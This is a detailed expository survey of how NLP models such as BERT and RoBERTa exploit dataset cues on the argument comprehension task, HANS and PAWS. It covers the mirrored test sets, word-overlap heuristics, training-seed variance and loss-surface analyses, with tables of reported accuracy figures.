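Niven and Kao cancelled all cues in the warrants by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the labels of the warrants swapped. This works because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", and the correct warrant is now "All other search engines redirect to Google". The mirrored test set contains both versions of every item, 888 in all. A rule that ignores the claim picks the same warrant in both versions, so it is right exactly once per pair and scores 50%.

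On this set, BERT's best run scored 53.3% and its median run 50.5%. Niven and Kao call the set "adversarial", but as the article in The Gradient points out, that word usually refers to inputs that mislead a model. Mirroring only makes the cues in the warrants uninformative.

The meaning of the chance-level score depends on the training data, which Niven and Kao describe inconsistently. In their paper, they report training these models on data mirrored in the same way as the test set. In a correction published with their code, they state that they used the original claims, "augmented with swapped warrants", and that this was important for breaking cues that depend on the claim and the warrant together.

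The Google item shows how such a cue can still work after mirroring. The claim and the correct warrant are both negative in the original and both positive in the copy, so a rule that picks the negative warrant only when the claim is negative gets both versions right. More generally, mirroring reverses both the claim and the answer, so such a rule keeps roughly the accuracy it had on the original items. A model trained on negated claims could learn the rule and score above chance without following any argument.

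Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The evidence comes close to supporting this for the models they fine-tuned, whose choices didn't change correctly when the claim was reversed, as they would have if the models followed the argument. But it doesn't show that BERT was incapable of learning the task. If the correction is accurate, the training data never showed the same pair of warrants with opposite claims and opposite answers. The dataset is also so small that a quarter of the runs failed even with the cues available.

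Habernal and colleagues had already supplied a mirrored training set with the original task, and their models scored at chance after training on it. They suggested that the items might be too similar for such simple models to tell apart.

The copies may also be harder than the originals. "People can choose not to use Google" is a natural reason to deny that Google is a harmful monopoly, but it reads more like a concession in an argument that Google is one. Habernal and colleagues had workers rate each alternative warrant from 0 to 2 for how logical it was and kept those that scored at least 0.68, so some of the resulting arguments are probably weak. The human scores, 79.8% for untrained people and 90.9% for trained people, come from the original items.

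### Later scores on the mirrored set

Four later studies tested other models on the mirrored data, with very different results. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested models without fine-tuning them. It joined the reason, a warrant and the claim into one text and checked which warrant led the model to give the text a higher probability. Rodrigues and colleagues reran six systems from the 2018 competition. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) and *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned pretrained models on the mirrored data.

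| Study | Model | Accuracy on mirrored data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | BERT-large, not fine-tuned | 51.7 |
| | RoBERTa-large, not fine-tuned | 59.9 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, May 2020 | GIST, winner of the competition | 50.0 |
| | NLITrans, best of the six | 55.5 |
| Huang and Zhu, February 2021 | BERT | 50.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 50.0 |
| Branco and colleagues, November 2021 | GPT-2-medium | 54.0 |
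| | T5-large | 74.3 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 81.5 |

The two results for fine-tuned RoBERTa are 31 points apart. Huang and Zhu split each item into two true-or-false questions, whereas Branco and colleagues trained the model to rank the two warrants and searched for a suitable learning rate. A score of exactly 50% may mean that training failed. Failed training is common on this task. In the experiments of Branco and colleagues, for example, the scores of another model, BART-large, had a standard deviation of 15 points over five runs.

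A fine-tuned model scored 81.5% on the mirrored set, but it may not have done so by following the arguments. Branco and colleagues repeated the test with parts of each item removed. RoBERTa's best run scored 83.1% on complete items, 50.0% without the claim, as the mirroring guarantees, and 78.5% without the reason. Removing the reason lowered the score by only 4.6 points, although the task is to connect the reason to the claim. The researchers took this as a strong sign that the model was using a shortcut.

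They then searched the warrants for cue words and found none. But this search could not have found a cue that depends on the claim, because productivity is calculated from the warrants alone. On mirrored data it is 0.5 for every word, as it was for all the frequent words and phrases they listed. The search would therefore have missed a match in negation between claim and warrant. It would also have missed the more legitimate strategy of choosing the warrant that fits the claim better. A person who saw only the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the two warrants could probably pick the correct one this way.

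Another of their tests suggests that whatever RoBERTa learned was fragile. A program replaced words in the test items with close synonyms, searching for substitutions that made the model fail, and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.6%. Some drop is expected because the program searches for the worst case. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five answer options, the same method lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 20 points, compared with 36 on the argument test.

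Models that never trained on this task provide better evidence of relevant knowledge, because they could not have learned cues from its labels. When Branco and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on one of three other commonsense tests instead, it scored between 58.9% and 62.7% on the mirrored set, close to the 59.9% that Zhou and colleagues got without any fine-tuning. RoBERTa thus seems to have learned something useful in its earlier training, though a general preference for texts with matching negation could account for part of its margin over chance.

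In *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020), training GPT-2 on artificial, logically valid arguments did not affect its performance on the argument comprehension task.

Feng and Hunter (2026) use the task for a different purpose in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, which tests a pipeline of several programs. The language model DeepSeek v3.2 writes the missing steps between a reason and a claim, then other programs translate the sentences into logical formulas and check whether the claim follows. The scores are for the whole pipeline, so they don't show how well DeepSeek alone would choose between warrants on the mirrored set.

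## HANS: test sentences on which matching words gives the wrong answer

Some cues in NLI depend on how the two sentences match. For example, high word overlap is associated with entailment. Two challenge sets from 2018 provided early evidence that models rely on such cues.

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced a single word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which counts as a contradiction. Crowd workers checked the resulting 8,193 pairs. People find these pairs easier than SNLI's, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. Three models that scored 85% to 88% on SNLI scored only 52% to 66% on the new pairs, where always answering "contradiction"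 would have scored 87%.

The models did well on synonyms (86% to almost 100%), but Glockner and colleagues attribute this to high word overlap rather than knowledge of the synonyms. On contradictions, accuracy depended on how often the two words had appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in the training data. ESIM was right on 40.2% of pairs whose words had never appeared this way, and on 98.5% of pairs whose words had done so at least 100 times.

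In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues examined a sample of a leading model's errors on MNLI and attributed 29% of them to word overlap, more than to any other cause. They then wrote programs that generate tests for this and other weaknesses. Their word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis, which lowers the overlap without changing the correct label. The accuracy of four published models fell from 70–74% to 47–58%, and a larger share of their errors came from incorrectly answering "neutral". Another test replaces a word with its antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", so the overlap is high. The same models labeled only 12–36% of these pairs correctly, and most of their errors came from incorrectly answering "entailment".

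Both results are consistent with models relying on word overlap, but they could have other explanations. The added phrase is itself odd, and a model may not know that two words are antonyms.

### Three rules based on matching words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set in which the label depends on sentence structure instead of on word knowledge of this kind. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, for predicting entailment:

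- The lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.
- The subsequence heuristic predicts entailment if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
- The constituent heuristic predicts entailment if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

Each rule works on some sentences and fails on others that look much the same (the arrow separates the premise from the hypothesis):

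| Heuristic | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The judge was paid by the actor → The actor paid the judge | The actor was paid by the judge → The actor paid the judge |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

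The three heuristics are nested. Every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run contains only words from the premise. The lexical overlap heuristic therefore applies wherever the subsequence or constituent heuristic does.

### Why a model could learn these rules from MNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training items on which each heuristic applies and gives the right or the wrong label. The last column follows from their counts:

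| Heuristic | Supporting items | Contradicting items | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

The 261 exceptions to the overlap rule may do little to stop a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation, while keeping the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 exceptions among 392,702 training items, or about one in 3,000. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

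Later counts of the exceptions differ, presumably because the researchers matched words in different ways. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) reports 241, while *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727. Even the highest figure is less than 0.2% of the training data. If exceptions are equally rare in the ordinary test set, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

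Supporting items are rare too, since the strict overlap rule applies to only 0.6% of the training items. A model therefore probably learns that entailment becomes more likely as word overlap increases, rather than learning the strict rule separately. The effect is the same when every word matches.

### How McCoy and colleagues built the test

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which the heuristic gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 items from each of the 30 templates. One template has the premise "The *N*₁ *P* the *N*₂ *V*" and the hypothesis "The *N*₂ *V*", where *N* is a noun, *P* a preposition and *V* a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". To keep the heuristics separate, the researchers made sure that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is an unbroken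 run of words from its premise, and that no hypothesis in the subsequence part is a constituent of its premise.

McCoy and colleagues also controlled for two other reasons a model might get an item right or wrong. If the test paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", a model could reject the second sentence because it is absurd, so they chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. They also controlled for exposure to verbs such as "believed", which can take either a noun or a whole clause. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this from training data in which "believed" only took a noun. They therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant pattern in the MNLI training data.

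HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear for these sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but a reader would probably assume otherwise. An answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" from a model trained on MNLI counts as non-entailment. Merging neutral and contradiction before training gave similar results.

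### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues tested four models, all trained on MNLI. DA compares individual words and ignores their order, ESIM reads the words in order, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The fourth was the smaller version of BERT. The table gives accuracy in %, and the last column is the average of the six parts of HANS:

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | HANS overall |
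|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

The overall score is misleading because models that behave very differently can get the same one. Half of the items are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. A model that picks one of MNLI's three labels at random also scores 50%, but it gets about a third of the entailments and two thirds of the other items right. BERT's overall score of 55% is only slightly above chance, and it got 97% of the entailments and 12% of the other items right. It nearly always answered "entailment", as a model that followed the heuristics would.

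BERT's accuracy varied by sentence type. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" paired with "The artist mentioned the senators", and 0% on non-entailed passives. It scored 39% on non-entailed conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists". But it also labeled 23% of entailed conjunctions as non-entailed, so part of the 39% probably reflects a general tendency to reject conjunction items.

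BERT's results on conditional sentences were similarly uneven. Half the time, it correctly judged that a sentence like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not entail "The senators ran". It never recognized that such a sentence also does not entail its main clause, here "The professors recommended the doctor".

SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the constituent items, although all three were trained on the same data. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that SPINN's use of grammatical structure helps it learn from this evidence.

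### Are the sentences too hard or too artificial?

To check how hard the items were, McCoy and colleagues gave samples to people. Three linguists who did not know the project scored 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with the 92% other researchers had measured on MNLI. The 76% excludes 105 of the 200 workers, who got at least one simple control question wrong.

HANS is therefore clearly harder than MNLI for ordinary readers. Some of its sentences are easy to misread at first. In "The senators paid in the office danced", a reader will probably take "paid" as the main verb and have to start again on reaching "danced". Psychologists have found that people sometimes keep the wrong reading of such sentences. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in one experiment said that Jerry had played the violin.

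But the workers' errors did not follow the heuristics. They were right on 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the non-entailed ones, whereas BERT's scores on the two halves were 85 points apart.

The sentences are also artificial, repeatedly describing lawyers, senators and tourists seeing or advising one another. Unfamiliar sentences can lower a model's score, but unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why almost all the errors go in the same direction, though it might in combination with word overlap. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, randomly changed letters in MNLI items on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence. This reduced the number of matching words, yet the models' accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailments and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions, which suggests that they leaned toward "entailment" when unsure.

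A model could therefore fail a HANS item because it cannot parse the sentence and relies on word overlap instead, even if it would not use that heuristic on an easier sentence. This explanation is plausible for "The senators paid in the office danced", but much less so for subject-object swaps, which are short sentences in ordinary English.

### Adding similar sentences to the training data

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, ESIM 99% or 100%, and SPINN at least 90%. DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right, because it does not use word order and so cannot distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor."

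The models might have just memorised the templates. To find out, the researchers trained each model five more times, each time leaving out six of the templates, and tested it on the missing ones. For some constructions, they left out the entailed and the non-entailed version together. BERT's accuracy on these, in %, before and after the extra training was:

| Construction missing from the extra training | Not entailed | Entailed |
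|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw …") | 25 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Relative clause ("The actors that danced …") | 18 → 84 | 99 → 100 |
| Adverb ("Probably …" / "Certainly …") | 8 → 84 | 100 → 96 |
| Clause after a verb ("said that …" / "remembered that …") | 22 → 98 | 99 → 43 |
| Clause after "unless" / "because" | 50 → 100 | 100 → 3 |
| Main clause next to "unless …" / "although …" | 0 → 17 | 100 → 97 |

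The top three rows show real transfer, because BERT learned to treat sentences that start with "probably" and "certainly" differently without extra training on either. But while BERT correctly rejected every hypothesis taken from a clause after "unless", it also rejected 97% of those taken from a clause after "because", so it had merely switched from accepting such clauses to rejecting them.

For passives, the researchers left either the entailed or the non-entailed examples out of the extra training. When it contained only entailed passives, BERT got every non-entailed one wrong. With only non-entailed passives, it got every entailed one wrong, although it had scored 100% on these before. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, associating passive premises with a single label.

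The extra training also helped on another research group's test, which uses comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". When the extra training included all 30 templates, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

### Was the fault in the data or in the model?

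Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a general way to answer this question. They take a trained model, continue its training on a small number of items from a challenge set, and then test it on both the original and the challenge data. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The challenge score rises to about the level of the original score, which does not fall. This suggests that the original training data lacked variety.
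- Neither score changes much. This suggests a weakness in the model.
- The original score falls. The two datasets then conflict in some way, for instance because one of them has artefacts that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to five of the tests by Naik and colleagues. On the word overlap and negation tests, training on 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap without hurting its MNLI score, so the data were probably at fault. Training on misspelled words barely helped. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed ESIM's whole gap but lowered its MNLI score substantially. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based on where the phrases "more than" and "less than" occur, solve about 82% of that test.

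The inoculation experiments did not include HANS, and McCoy and colleagues added far more data than an inoculation would. But by the same criteria, the results for BERT and ESIM suggest that the weakness lies in the training data, since both models learned HANS and did slightly better on MNLI than before. The DA model itself has a weakness, and its MNLI score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. SPINN learned HANS but lost about three points on MNLI.

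A model can close the gap between ordinary and counterexample items without learning the general skill. Naik and colleagues trained a BiLSTM on items with the phrase "and false is not true" until it handled them nearly as well as ordinary items (68.9%). When they replaced the phrase with "green is not red", its accuracy fell to 49.0%. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) reports a similar limit for sentence structure. A model trained on simple examples of a construction did worse on complex examples than one trained on complex examples. HANS is also easy to learn. Tu and colleagues found that models trained directly on it quickly reached 100%, while the same number of examples from PAWS, the paraphrase test with swapped words, only brought them to around 90%.

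*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence because it uses much less data, none of it from HANS. The paper compares two explanations for BERT's failure. Either BERT did not learn the necessary grammar in pretraining, or it knows the grammar but did not learn from MNLI that the task requires it. If the second explanation is right, a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

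They made such examples by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labeled each swapped sentence as not entailed by the original. This label isn't always correct, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller presumably also met the buyer, but the wrong labels did not lower BERT's accuracy on MNLI.

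Adding 1,215 of these examples raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items in HANS from 28% to 73%. The 28% figure comes from 100 training runs, and *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) documents that such runs vary widely on HANS. About 400 examples were enough to reach 100% on subject-object swaps. Accuracy also rose from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases, which the new examples did not target. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels had no such effect.

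These results suggest that BERT already had much of the relevant grammatical knowledge. Passives were an exception, with accuracy reaching only 13%. Min and colleagues think pretraining may not have prepared BERT well for them. BERT could still learn passives, since it got all of them right after McCoy and colleagues included both kinds in the extra training.

Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed MNLI training examples with the most word overlap. As they removed more, the HANS scores of most pretrained models fell to about chance, while removing the same number of random examples made no real difference. Pretrained models thus rely on these few examples to do better than chance on HANS. A BERT without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS even with all of these examples included, so pretraining matters too.

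Models also take longer to learn the exceptions. In the same experiments, BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped rising after about three passes over the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off will get a model that relies more on word overlap than it would after further training.

Larger models generally do better, but only above a certain size. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on MNLI:

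| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI (%) | HANS overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 82.1 |

These figures come from the researchers' own training program. With a widely used standard program, BERT-base scored almost the same on MNLI but only 54.0% on HANS. Low scores are still common. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava measured 52.4% for BERT-base overall and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap items, which a debiasing method raised to 54.3%.

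Large language models without fine-tuning also vary in how well they do on HANS. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama and Mistral models did poorly with no examples in the prompt and much better with even one. The small model Gemma 3 1B, however, scored 52.3% with examples, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

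A large model can still learn the heuristic if its training data consistently support it. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on MNLI and then on artificial examples in which every entailment had full word overlap and no other item did. Its accuracy dropped toward zero on the HANS items that had word overlap but no entailment.

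## Why identical training runs differ in their reliance on word overlap

The first HANS results gave a single score for each model. To find out how much such a score depends on chance, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes over the same examples. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples.

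On MNLI's development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. Any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average, and 526 of the 9,815 items defeated all 100. But their accuracy varied widely on the HANS items in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise without following from it (in %):

| Non-entailed overlap items | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
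|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All five | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |

With 1,000 items per construction, sampling error would move a score by only one or two points, so these are real differences between the models. Scores on ordinary test sets often exaggerate such differences. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but Jordan estimates it would be only 0.21 points on unlimited data from the same source. Most of the variation therefore came from which items were in the test set.

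BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps in the original HANS experiment. This matches the lowest score among the 100 runs, so it was partly bad luck. The finding that BERT fails on passives is much more reliable, since no run got more than 4% of them right.

### Comparing methods when runs vary

Suppose a researcher compares a new training method with ordinary fine-tuning, using *n* runs of each. If single runs of both have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

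σ√(2/*n*).

If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two methods with one run each has a standard deviation of 17 points. A method with no effect would seem to raise or lower accuracy by at least 17 points about a third of the time. Reducing the standard deviation of the difference to 5 points takes about 12 runs of each method.

Many comparisons still use only a few training runs. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava measured average scores for BERT of 9.5% with normal fine-tuning and 54.3% with a debiasing method. Each average came from three runs, and the standard deviations were 9.8 and 18.9 points. The 45-point gap is probably too large to be due to the random seeds alone. But a variant of the method averaged 55.5%, and three runs are too few to show that it is better.

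Large models have this problem too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and reports that the choice of seed mattered more than any change to the data or the training recipe. The paper estimates that confirming the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

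### Why the training data leave the choice open

Fine-tuning minimises the average of −ln *p* over the training examples, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of only 1% on each of the 128 exceptions to the overlap rule that it can't get right just by spotting a negation. Each exception then adds about 4.6 to the total loss, which raises the average over all 392,702 examples by

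128 × 4.6 / 392,702 ≈ 0.0015.

The model could make up for this by raising its probability for the correct label from 80% to 80.12% on the other examples. The training loss is therefore nearly the same for a model that follows the overlap rule and one that understands the grammar.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many local minima, settings of the parameters that no small change can improve, many of them equally attractive. The starting values and the order of the examples would then determine which one a run reaches. They propose making the outcome more consistent by building models with a stronger preference for grammatical rules or by training models on data with more varied constructions.

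Training may also favour rules that are easy to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. Availability is harder to define, and researchers have proposed several measures of it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* that networks sometimes rely on an easier feature over a more predictive one.

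Networks often learn the easier feature first during training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes an experiment with coloured pictures of digits in which a network quickly learned to use the colour, a shortcut, and only later relied mainly on the digit's shape.

Models also rely more on a shortcut when it predicts the label more reliably in training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) tested this by adding a prefix that names a label to each MNLI hypothesis. In the training data, the prefix named the correct label with probability *p* and a random one otherwise, but in the test data it was always random. With ordinary training, test accuracy was 80.1% when *p* was 0.2 and 55.9% when *p* was 0.8.

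Exceptions to the overlap rule are rare and slow to learn, so BERT's HANS score keeps rising after its MNLI score has levelled off. Tu and colleagues found that BERT needed more than 15 passes through the training data to bring its training loss close to zero on non-entailed examples in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) confirms that training for more than 10 passes substantially improves BERT's HANS score with newer software.

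The 100 runs stopped after three passes, when BERT was still learning the exceptions, so some of the differences between them may reflect how far each had got. But the variation persisted with longer training. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base five times for up to 20 passes, and its accuracy on the overlap part of HANS had a standard deviation of 4.9 points. BERT's scores hardly vary on the entailed items, which make up half of that part, so the standard deviation on the non-entailed half was probably about 10 points.

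### Separate regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined where the same 100 models had ended up. They treated all the parameters of a model as one long vector θ and moved in a straight line between two models A and B:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

At each tenth of the way, they measured the loss on 512 ordinary MNLI items. If two models lie in the same basin, or valley, of the loss surface, the loss stays low all along the line. If it rises in between, there is a barrier:

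barrier = max over α of [ *L*(θ(α)) − (α*L*(θ_A) + (1 − α)*L*(θ_B)) ].

The researchers took the highest barrier on any stretch of the line as the distance between two models, then grouped models that were close together. They used no HANS data for this, but the two groups differed clearly on HANS:

| | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
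| Accuracy on non-entailed overlap items | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on those items | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Neither group had learned the intended task. The smaller group behaved much as if word order did not matter. The larger group did better on the overlap items but tended to do worse on the constituent items, where the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models in the larger group had learned to recognise clauses and then used them as a shortcut.

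Based on the figures in the table, the two regions explain only about 30% of the variance on the overlap items. The rest lies within the groups, mostly the larger one.

It is unclear whether more training would have moved models out of the smaller group. Juneja and colleagues looked into this with 100 BERT models fine-tuned on the Quora paraphrase data. These models also formed two groups. During training, some models near the boundary moved from the worse group toward the better one, but those near the centre of either group settled more firmly in it. These runs also lasted only three passes through the data, so they don't show what much longer training would do.

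The link between region and strategy is weaker on the Quora data. On PAWS, the test with swapped words, the better group had an F1 score of 43.6 and the other group 42.4. The groups differed much more on the ordinary Quora test, relative to the variation within each group. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to word order may not be the best description of the difference between the groups.

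The regions also depend on the model and the training procedure. RoBERTa models did better on the overlap items and formed no clear groups. With BERT, training the new classification layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model removed most of the grouping but changed the HANS scores only slightly.

### PAWS: the same words in a different order

Counterexamples to word overlap are even scarcer in the Quora data than in MNLI. Tu and colleagues count 247 training pairs that use exactly the same words but are not paraphrases, out of about 364,000. Zhang and colleagues built PAWS to supply more. Their main method works in four steps:

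1. A program tags each word in a sentence with its part of speech and identifies the names of people, places and organisations.
2. It keeps the sequence of tags as a template and refills each slot with a word or name from the same sentence that has the same tag.
3. A language model scores the results for fluency. The program keeps the best new sentence if its log-probability is at most 3 below that of the original.
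4. People correct or reject faulty sentences, and five people judge whether each pair has the same meaning. Only pairs on which at least four agree go into the experiments.

Swapping words turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Of the pairs produced this way, 67% of those from Quora and 88% of those from Wikipedia are not paraphrases. A dataset with only word-swapped pairs could teach a model the opposite shortcut, that sentences with the same words differ in meaning.

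Zhang and colleagues added back-translated pairs to balance the Wikipedia part. They translated sentences into German and back into English, which often changes the word order but rarely the meaning. For instance, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" became "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". About 95% of these pairs were paraphrases. The translation systems did poorly on Quora questions, so the Quora part has only swapped pairs.

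BERT was one of six models that they trained on the Quora data with and without PAWS pairs (accuracy in %):

| Model | Ordinary Quora test | PAWS, without PAWS training | PAWS, with PAWS training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DA | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

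Some of these recoveries are less impressive than they look, because always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 68.7% on the PAWS pairs from Quora, more than ESIM or DA achieved. Since DA ignores word order, its 34-point gain probably comes from learning to label pairs with high word overlap as non-paraphrases. On the better balanced Wikipedia pairs, where the same answer would score 55.8%, DA reached 57.1% and BERT 90.4%.

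The skill carried over only partly between the two sources. Zhang and colleagues measured this for DIIN with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model ranks paraphrases above other pairs. On Wikipedia pairs, DIIN scored 46.0 after training on Quora data alone, 70.5 with the Quora part of PAWS added, and 92.9 with the Wikipedia part added instead.

DIIN has only 590,000 parameters and no pretrained encoder, yet after training on 12,000 suitable examples it came within about a point of BERT on the Quora part of PAWS. Pretraining therefore made little difference there.

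### What pretraining changes

Pretraining matters more when counterexamples are rare. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary MNLI and Quora data and averaged five runs of each (accuracy in %):

| Model | HANS overall | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1 | 39.5 |

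Pretraining and model size helped a great deal on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models are better at generalising from a few counterexamples but still need some to learn from. This would explain why most of them fell to about chance on HANS when trained without MNLI's high-overlap, non-entailed examples, which made up 6.4% of the training data. Quora has fewer counterexamples than MNLI, and those in PAWS are harder to learn. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar.

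Training on several datasets at once also helped. When BERT learned the Quora task together with SNLI, MNLI and HANS, its PAWS score rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. The gain could have come from counterexamples in the NLI data, so the researchers tried removing different examples:

| Removed from the combined training data | PAWS score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 Quora counterexamples | 38.2 |
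| 228 random Quora examples | 44.3 |
| 727 MNLI counterexamples | 44.3 |
| 727 random MNLI examples | 45.0 |

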